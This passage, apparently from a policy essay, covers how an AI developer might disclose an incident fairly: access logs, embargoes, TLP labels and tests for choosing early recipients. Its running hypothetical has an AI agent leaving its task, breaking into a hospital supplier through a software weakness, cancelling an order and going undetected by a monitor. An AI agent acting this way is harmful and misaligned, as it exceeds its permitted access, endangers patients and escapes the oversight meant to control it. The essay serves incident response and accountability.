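Any recipient should be able to report one of these events, and someone outside the developer, such as an evaluator, should be able to confirm it. The developer also needs a publishable version of the core account from the first day, because otherwise the embargo may end before its staff have agreed on the text.

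### 7. Log who received what

The access log should list each recipient, along with the name of the person who received the information, the time, the version, the TLP label and the action that justified sending it. It should also cover phone calls and meetings, because a developer may disclose more in conversation than in writing. If the account later changes, the log also shows who needs the correction.

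Some companies may prefer to log only the organisations that receive a report, which involves less personal data and less work. For sensitive documents, individuals' names are worth recording too, because they help to trace a leak and show who might have had to stop trading shares. The developer could also make small hidden changes to each copy so that it can trace a leaked passage to its source, but recipients who discover the changes may wonder what else differs between their copies. Printing the recipient's name on every page is simpler and will deter most people from leaking.

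The agencies recommend tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs of what agents do. The access log should have the same protection, because the people who keep it may later want to claim they told a victim sooner than they did.

Before publication, the developer should ask each recipient what it did with the information, and add the answer to the log.

### 8. Publish the log with the full report

Readers of the full report need to know who saw it before them, so that customers, for example, can ask a supplier why it didn't warn them.

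Publishing every entry could do harm, because the log may identify a victim that wants to stay anonymous or show attackers which organisations run a weak product. It is better for the developer to publish the log with organisations' names where possible and descriptions such as "a hospital supplier" elsewhere. An auditor or evaluator can hold the complete version and confirm that the public version matches it. If the developer kept the log private and only let an auditor check it, the public would depend entirely on the auditor.

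The published log should include the original publication date, any change to it and the reason. It should also list the annexes that remain confidential, with a date for reviewing each one.

### The hospital supplier, step by step

In the hospital example, suppose the agent got in through a weakness in widely used ordering software and cancelled an order. The developer stops the agent on the day of discovery but still treats the danger as continuing, because a hospital may run short of supplies. Once the supplier has restored the order, the remaining danger is that someone else will use the same weakness.

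The maker of the software expects to have a fix in ten days, so the developer promises to publish the weakness on day 10, or earlier if the fix is ready. The developer schedules the full report for day 14 to give the evaluator a week with the evidence. A large hospital group also asks for early access, but it uses different software and has nothing to repair, so the developer tells it to wait for the public statement.

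On day 6, a researcher with no connection to the case publishes a description of the weakness. Because this is independent discovery, the embargo on that part of the report ends. That afternoon, the developer and the software's maker publish instructions for switching off the vulnerable feature. The account of why the agent left its task is unfinished, so it keeps its original release date.

The published log might look like this.

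| Day | Recipient | What it received | Label | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A hospital supplier | Accounts, times, the cancelled order and the feature to switch off | TLP:AMBER | Restored the order and warned its customers |
| 0 | The software's maker | Full details of the weakness | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Released a fix on day 9 |
| 1 | A national cybersecurity agency | The product, the weakness and the feature to switch off | TLP:AMBER | Warned other suppliers on day 2 |
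| 2 | Two rival developers | The gap in the contractor's test network | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Paused their tests; one found a stray agent |
| 2 | Everyone | A short statement that an incident had happened and had stopped | TLP:CLEAR | |
| 6 | Everyone | The weakness and how to switch off the feature | TLP:CLEAR | |
| 7 | An outside evaluator | Transcripts and the draft report | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Corrected two errors |
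| 14 | Everyone | The full report and this log | TLP:CLEAR | |

Only three organisations knew about the weakness in the software before day 6. Under the original plan, two of them would have held the information for ten days and the third for nine, a total of 29 days. If each organisation had a one in a thousand chance of leaking it on any given day, the overall chance of a leak would have been about 3%. If the developer had sent everything on day 0 to those three, the two rivals, the evaluator and 20 large hospitals, the chance would have been about 23%.

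The full report omits the supplier's name, at the supplier's request, and the details of a monitor that failed to detect the agent. The log lists day 30 as the date for publishing the monitor details or explaining why they are still dangerous.

### Signs that a head start is going wrong

One extension of an embargo can be reasonable, for example when a fix fails its final test. A second deserves suspicion, especially if the reason has changed or nobody has said what work remains. The developer can commit in advance to publishing a notice with the new date for any extension after the first. The notice needn't describe the weakness.

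Recipients with no task are easy to find in the log because the entry for their action will be blank or something like "for awareness". They may also ask mostly about the timing of the announcement rather than what to check. If several recipients are customers or investors, the company has probably begun using the report to manage its relationships.

The public report may also leave out information that the developer gave its partners. Some omissions are necessary, so a longer confidential version proves little. A reader with both versions should judge each omission by the harm that publishing the passage could do. That harm can justify withholding details of an unrepaired weakness, but almost never the number of earlier warnings or the date on which the company first knew. If a passage is dangerous only until the weakness is repaired, the developer should add it to the public report after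 the repair.

Sometimes a company fixes the problem and never publishes anything. The July guide warns software suppliers against these silent fixes, which would be harder to notice after an AI incident because customers may not receive an update that prompts questions. The early readers may be the only outsiders who know that a report is due, so their agreements should let them reveal that the incident happened if the publication date passes without a report.

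## Checking whether a head start is fair

Outsiders can see from a published access log who read a report early, but they also need a way to judge whether the choice of early readers was fair. Philosophy offers limited help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes delayed and selective disclosure as part of "a largely unexplored terrain for applied political philosophy".

Hospitals have had to decide which patients get scarce treatment first, and governments have had to decide whom to warn about terrorist threats. The five tests below are based on both kinds of decision, so they apply to AI incidents only by analogy.

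1. Priority follows exposure and the ability to act.
2. Equally exposed parties get equal treatment.
3. No recipient profits from private knowledge.
4. The burden on the uninformed has a time limit, and the developer justifies it to them afterwards.
5. The criteria are public, and people can challenge them.

Many hospital studies use a framework called accountability for reasonableness, developed by Norman Daniels and James Sabin. Its premise is that people who can't agree on who should come first may still agree on a fair way to decide. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a case study of a Ugandan hospital, lists the framework's four conditions. Decision makers must rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, publish their decisions and reasons, and let people challenge them. Someone must also enforce those three conditions.

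### Exposure and the ability to act

A party is exposed if the incident could still harm it or the people who rely on it. It can act if a warning would let it prevent some of that harm. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*, an analysis of ethical guidance for intensive care, describes Daniels's argument that health needs matter so much because health gives people access to other opportunities. Patients depend on a hospital supplier's deliveries, so their needs are a good reason to warn the supplier before telling a newspaper or an investor.

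US intelligence agencies follow a similar principle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"* lists the agencies' internal procedures for warning people in danger, which also cover threats to institutions and places of business.

A test based on ability to act could favour organisations that are already well protected. A bank with a security team on duty all night can act on almost any warning, while a rural clinic may be unable to use a technical note at all. The test would rank the clinic below the bank, even if the clinic's patients had more to lose.

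However, who can act depends partly on how the developer writes the warning. If the clinic could follow a two-line instruction to switch off a feature, the developer should send that instead of a technical note. The developer should judge each organisation by what that organisation could do with the most helpful warning the developer could write. Some organisations will still be unable to act until a repair exists. They have a weaker claim to the technical details, though they may need to know enough to prepare for a disruption.

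### Equal warning for equal danger

On 5 December 1988, the US embassy in Helsinki received a threat that someone would bomb a Pan American flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. *Understanding Terrorism Warnings* (Stewart, 2013) recounts that aviation officials and the State Department warned only some people. On 21 December, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103. Critics objected that the authorities had warned travelling government employees but not the public. The warning hadn't reached everyone in government either, and two of Stewart's colleagues died on the flight.

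Since Congress changed the law in 1990, officials may warn selected air travellers "only if the threat applies only to those travelers", according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. The State Department adopted a similar "no double standard" policy for other dangers. Under the version in its *Consular Information Program* (2012), an embassy that warns its staff should generally also warn private American citizens who face the same threat.

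The policy has two useful exceptions. An embassy can warn a specific target privately, and it can inform people who could find out more, help counter the threat or help decide whom to warn. In the hospital example, the supplier is a specific target, and the maker of the ordering software can help counter the threat. But if an embassy tells its network of American businesses about a specific and credible threat, it must also tell the other Americans in the country. A developer that briefs its large customers about a weakness should also warn everyone else whose systems have that weakness.

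Stewart's main criticism is that the policy led to too many warnings. It was originally for credible, specific threats, but officials applied it to almost every threat because they feared blame for staying silent. The public could no longer tell which warnings were serious, and Stewart thinks this caused alert fatigue. Stewart is an experienced observer but did not measure this effect. A developer that feared lawsuits could easily behave the same way and send reports of every near-miss to thousands of organisations.

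A developer can treat organisations equally without sending many warnings, because it can decide that some dangers are too remote to warn anyone about. It should set the threshold for a warning before it knows which organisations an incident has affected, so that it can't lower the threshold for a valued customer. The first test guards against treating everyone equally by warning nobody.

### No profit from private knowledge

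People left out of a warning might accept that a hospital needed it first, but they would have no reason to accept an investor hearing first in order to sell shares. Regulation Fair Disclosure applies similar reasoning to listed companies.

A strictly applied ban on profit, though, would exclude many useful recipients, because there is little point in warning organizations that could not benefit. A security firm charges the customers it protects, a hospital that avoids an attack keeps its income, and a rival developer that fixes its test network has a better product.

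The developer can ask whether the recipient would still benefit if everyone else learned the same thing at the same moment. The hospital would still benefit from switching off the faulty feature, but the investor could no longer sell at the old price. The security firm would still earn its normal fees, but it could not win customers by being the only firm with a detection rule. To reduce that advantage, the developer can give the same warning to competing firms whose customers are equally exposed, and forbid all of them to advertise their early access.

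This test will miss some abuse, because profit is hard to detect when it leaves no public trace. That is a reason to avoid giving early access to anyone with a strong motive to misuse the report, even if they sign an agreement not to.

### A limited burden, justified afterwards

While some people have a head start, everyone else runs a risk they don't know about and can't consent to. The article *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* discusses one defence of secrecy, Dennis Thompson's suggestion that citizens might agree to some secret policies if they had the chance.

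Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* examines a similar rule proposed by the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson. Under this rule, a government may keep the details of a policy secret, but it must disclose the policy itself and the fact that it is withholding details. Citizens can then judge the policy in advance and review the details later.

For AI incidents, that means publishing the rules for early access before anything happens, announcing an incident even while some details stay secret, and explaining the delay when it ends. The explanation should go directly to the people who waited, because they may never read the full report.

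Sagar doubts that such a rule can control a government. Only officials know how much harm disclosure would do, so relying on their estimate is "like asking the suspect to provide the evidence". A developer is in the same position when it estimates the danger of publishing its own failure. An evaluator who had the full evidence and was free to publish an objection would provide a check on that estimate.

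In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that if necessity permits secrecy above some threshold of danger, each unforeseen threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold. The UK government, for example, used a veto meant for exceptional cases to withhold cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner warned that the most important minutes would always count as exceptional.

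Mokrosinska also argues that a good outcome doesn't justify secrecy after the fact. People may be glad that someone broke a rule without accepting that it was right. A developer therefore can't defend a long embargo just by pointing out that no attack happened. It has to show that the delay was reasonable given what it knew when it chose to wait, and followed a rule it had already published.

### Measuring the burden

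Suppose a weakness exposes 1,000 organisations, each with a 0.1% daily risk of an incident. The developer tells 100 of them right away, and they are safe after one day. It tells the other 900 on day 7, when a fix arrives that protects them immediately.

The expected number of incidents is the number of organisations multiplied by the days of exposure and the daily risk. This gives 0.1 incidents for the first group (100 × 1 × 0.001) and 6.3 for the second (900 × 7 × 0.001). Each organisation in the second group has a risk of about 0.7%, seven times the risk in the first.

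Whether this is fair depends on what else the developer could have done.

| Plan | Risk for each of the 100 | Risk for each of the 900 | Expected incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell 100 on day 0 and 900 on day 7 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.4 |
| Tell nobody until day 7 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 7.0 |
| Tell everyone on day 0, with no change in the daily risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Tell everyone on day 0, with the daily risk rising to 1% | 1% | 1% | 10.0 |

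The last two rows show the case where every organisation can protect itself within a day, even without the fix. In that case, telling everyone at once is clearly better if attackers learn nothing from the wider warning. A staged release produces fewer incidents overall only if telling everyone would multiply the daily risk by more than 6.4, and it leaves the 900 better off only if the risk would be multiplied by more than seven.

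Those thresholds fall if the 900 are slower to act. If they need three days to protect themselves without the fix, a staged release is better for them if the wider warning would multiply the daily risk by more than about 2.3. If they can do nothing until the fix arrives, any increase in risk is a reason to wait. The developer should therefore find out what the second group could do without the fix before deciding to delay its warning.

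Each extra day of delay adds 0.9 expected incidents to the second group, so a developer that wants to postpone publication by a week has to explain what benefit justifies another 6.3 expected incidents. The risk of leaks further weakens the case for staging, since at the illustrative leak rate used earlier, there is a 50% chance that at least one of 100 recipients leaks the report within a week.

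A staged release that lowers total harm is easy to justify when the people who wait are also safer than they would have been under an immediate public warning, but harder when they are worse off. Suppose the two groups have 500 organisations each, and telling everyone on day 0 would raise the daily risk to 0.5%. An immediate warning would lead to five expected incidents and a staged release to four. But under the staged release, each organisation in the second group would have a 0.7% risk instead of 0.5%, so the developer would be protecting the first group partly at the second group's expense.

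*If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* (Badano, 2017) criticises cost-effectiveness calculations in healthcare for this kind of trade. Adding up benefits ignores the fact that people lead separate lives, and can sacrifice individuals for the sake of groups. An organisation in the second group that suffers an attack gains nothing from the attacks that others avoided.

Still, refusing every such trade would allow a tiny increase in one group's risk to block a large reduction in everyone else's. A reasonable compromise is to accept the gap if the total reduction is large, money can repair the possible losses, and the developer pays for them. Preventing one of five expected incidents probably isn't a large enough reduction. Compensation afterwards is also a poor substitute for a warning if the second group's extra risk includes injury to patients.

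The calculation also can't show whether the developer chose the first 100 fairly. Health researchers, too, often evaluate either how organisations set priorities or the consequences, but not both. Of the 16 studies reviewed in *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level*, eleven judged only the process, two judged only its consequences, and three judged both.

### Public criteria that people can challenge

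Publishing the criteria helps expose bad ones. Immanuel Kant proposed that a principle of action is unjust if announcing it would defeat its purpose. A developer that announced "we warn our most profitable customers first" would face objections from everyone else and might have to abandon the policy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two difficulties with Kant's test. A police raid can be just even if announcing its date would defeat its purpose. An announcement can also fail because people misunderstand it or dislike a fair demand. So a developer should publish its general rules without revealing which weak system it is about to discuss, or with whom. It should also consider whether objections are good ones, not just whether people object.

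Those who grant valuable access often don't publish their criteria for choosing who gets it. In June 2026, the US government let more than 100 organisations use Mythos 5 without revealing how it would vet them (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026).

Experience in hospitals suggests that the test is hard to meet. According to *Setting healthcare priorities in hospitals*, a review of empirical studies, managers often told only the people involved in a decision about it, and didn't explain their reasons. Politics, personal relationships and skill at persuasion also affected the decisions. Only four of 12 studies reported a formal way to appeal.

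A fair procedure can't settle every disagreement. *The ethical canary*, a paper on moral justification in healthcare, notes that people disagree about what makes a procedure fair and which reasons are relevant. A developer could follow its published criteria perfectly even if those criteria were unfair.

Appeals can also be too slow for incidents, since one that takes a month is useless when the head start lasts a week. Most challenges should therefore happen before an incident, when organisations can object to the criteria or ask to join the register of contacts. During an incident, someone other than the person who made the list should be able to add a missing organisation within hours. Afterwards, an outside reviewer can hear complaints and recommend changes to the rules. These steps don't make the rules fair by themselves, but they give those who were left out a chance to show why they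 should have been included.

### Hard cases

**A large customer and a volunteer.** A developer knows that the same weakness affects a large paying customer and a volunteer who runs a small website. If it warns the customer first because of the contract, it fails the second test. It might have a better reason if the customer's system supports thousands of patients and one employee is making all the warning calls. Even then, a delay of an hour is much easier to defend than a delay of a week. The volunteer may also need simpler instructions, but both should get their instructions the same day.

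**An official who holds shares.** Suppose an official can disconnect a hospital system but owns shares in the developer. The official could act on the report, but the shares are a good reason to send it to a colleague instead. If no colleague is available and patients are in danger, the developer should call the official anyway, record the call and remind the official not to trade. It shouldn't let the official help decide when to tell the public, because a delay could protect the value of the shares.

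Every rival that uses the same faulty test contractor as the developer has a strong claim to a warning, including companies outside the Frontier Model Forum. The third test becomes harder to meet if a customer is about to choose between the developer and one of those rivals, because the rival would know about the incident and the customer would not. Publishing a short statement before the customer decides would remove most of that advantage and stop the developer from winning the contract by keeping quiet.

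A newspaper given an exclusive usually can't repair anything, so it fails the first test as an early recipient. It also profits from being first, and the developer may hope for gentler coverage in return. Journalists do need time to read a long report properly, so the developer could give every interested news organisation the same copy a few hours early, once the affected parties know. None of this applies to a newspaper that discovers the incident itself, because the developer didn't give it the information.

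**A foreign public may learn last.** Suppose the agent entered a supplier in Portugal, and the developer publishes a warning only in English on its American website. Portuguese hospitals may miss it for days, although they are at least as exposed as American ones. The State Department's policy protects US citizens, so it doesn't help these hospitals. But a developer has no comparable duty to put its own country's citizens first, and translating a short warning takes little effort.

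Portugal's government might ask for a delay to avoid alarm. The State Department's manual allows embassies, with permission, to tell a host government that a travel warning is coming, but never to negotiate its contents. A developer can adopt the same rule. It can consider a short delay for a specific security reason, but it shouldn't leave citizens exposed to spare their government embarrassment.

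### What people think about early access

No known survey or experiment tests whether people trust an incident report less when they know that others saw it first. The closest evidence is about trust in AI companies generally and reactions to other kinds of disclosure.

Polls in the United States show little confidence in AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and many doubted that the companies could regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a Quinnipiac University poll published around 1 October, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 86% supported mandatory independent safety standards, according to Elbalad News' Arabic report, *استطلاع: 86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة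 مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Neither poll, as reported, included questions about incident reports or early access. The results suggest that many Americans would start out distrustful, but they don't show whether a public access log would reduce that distrust.

Experiments on disclosing AI use, a different kind of disclosure, give some reason for caution. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a study of generative AI in Denmark and Romania, summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line notice or a detailed notice. Only the detailed notice reduced trust, but both notices made readers check sources more often.

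A long list of early readers might likewise make people more suspicious than a short statement would. But admitting to using AI is very different from admitting that an investor or a victim saw a report early, and 40 participants is a small sample. Readers may also be right to trust a developer less, for example after learning that it gave its investors a week's notice.

Companies may have little incentive to find out how the public would react. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, finds that most don't publicly acknowledge any AI risks. Companies that acknowledge them gain little credit and may attract criticism. Outsiders can't tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that doesn't manage them at all. The same could happen with access logs if only a few developers publish them, which is an argument for all of them to start together.

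Daniels and Sabin expect open and consistent procedures to make decisions more acceptable to the people affected. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* is a protocol for studying their framework in English health organisations and contains no results.

A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give people the same incident report but tell them different things about who had read it first, such as nobody, the victim, a government or a group of investors. Some participants could learn this from the report itself and others from a later news story. Undisclosed access for investors would probably damage trust the most and disclosed access for the victim the least, but this is a guess.
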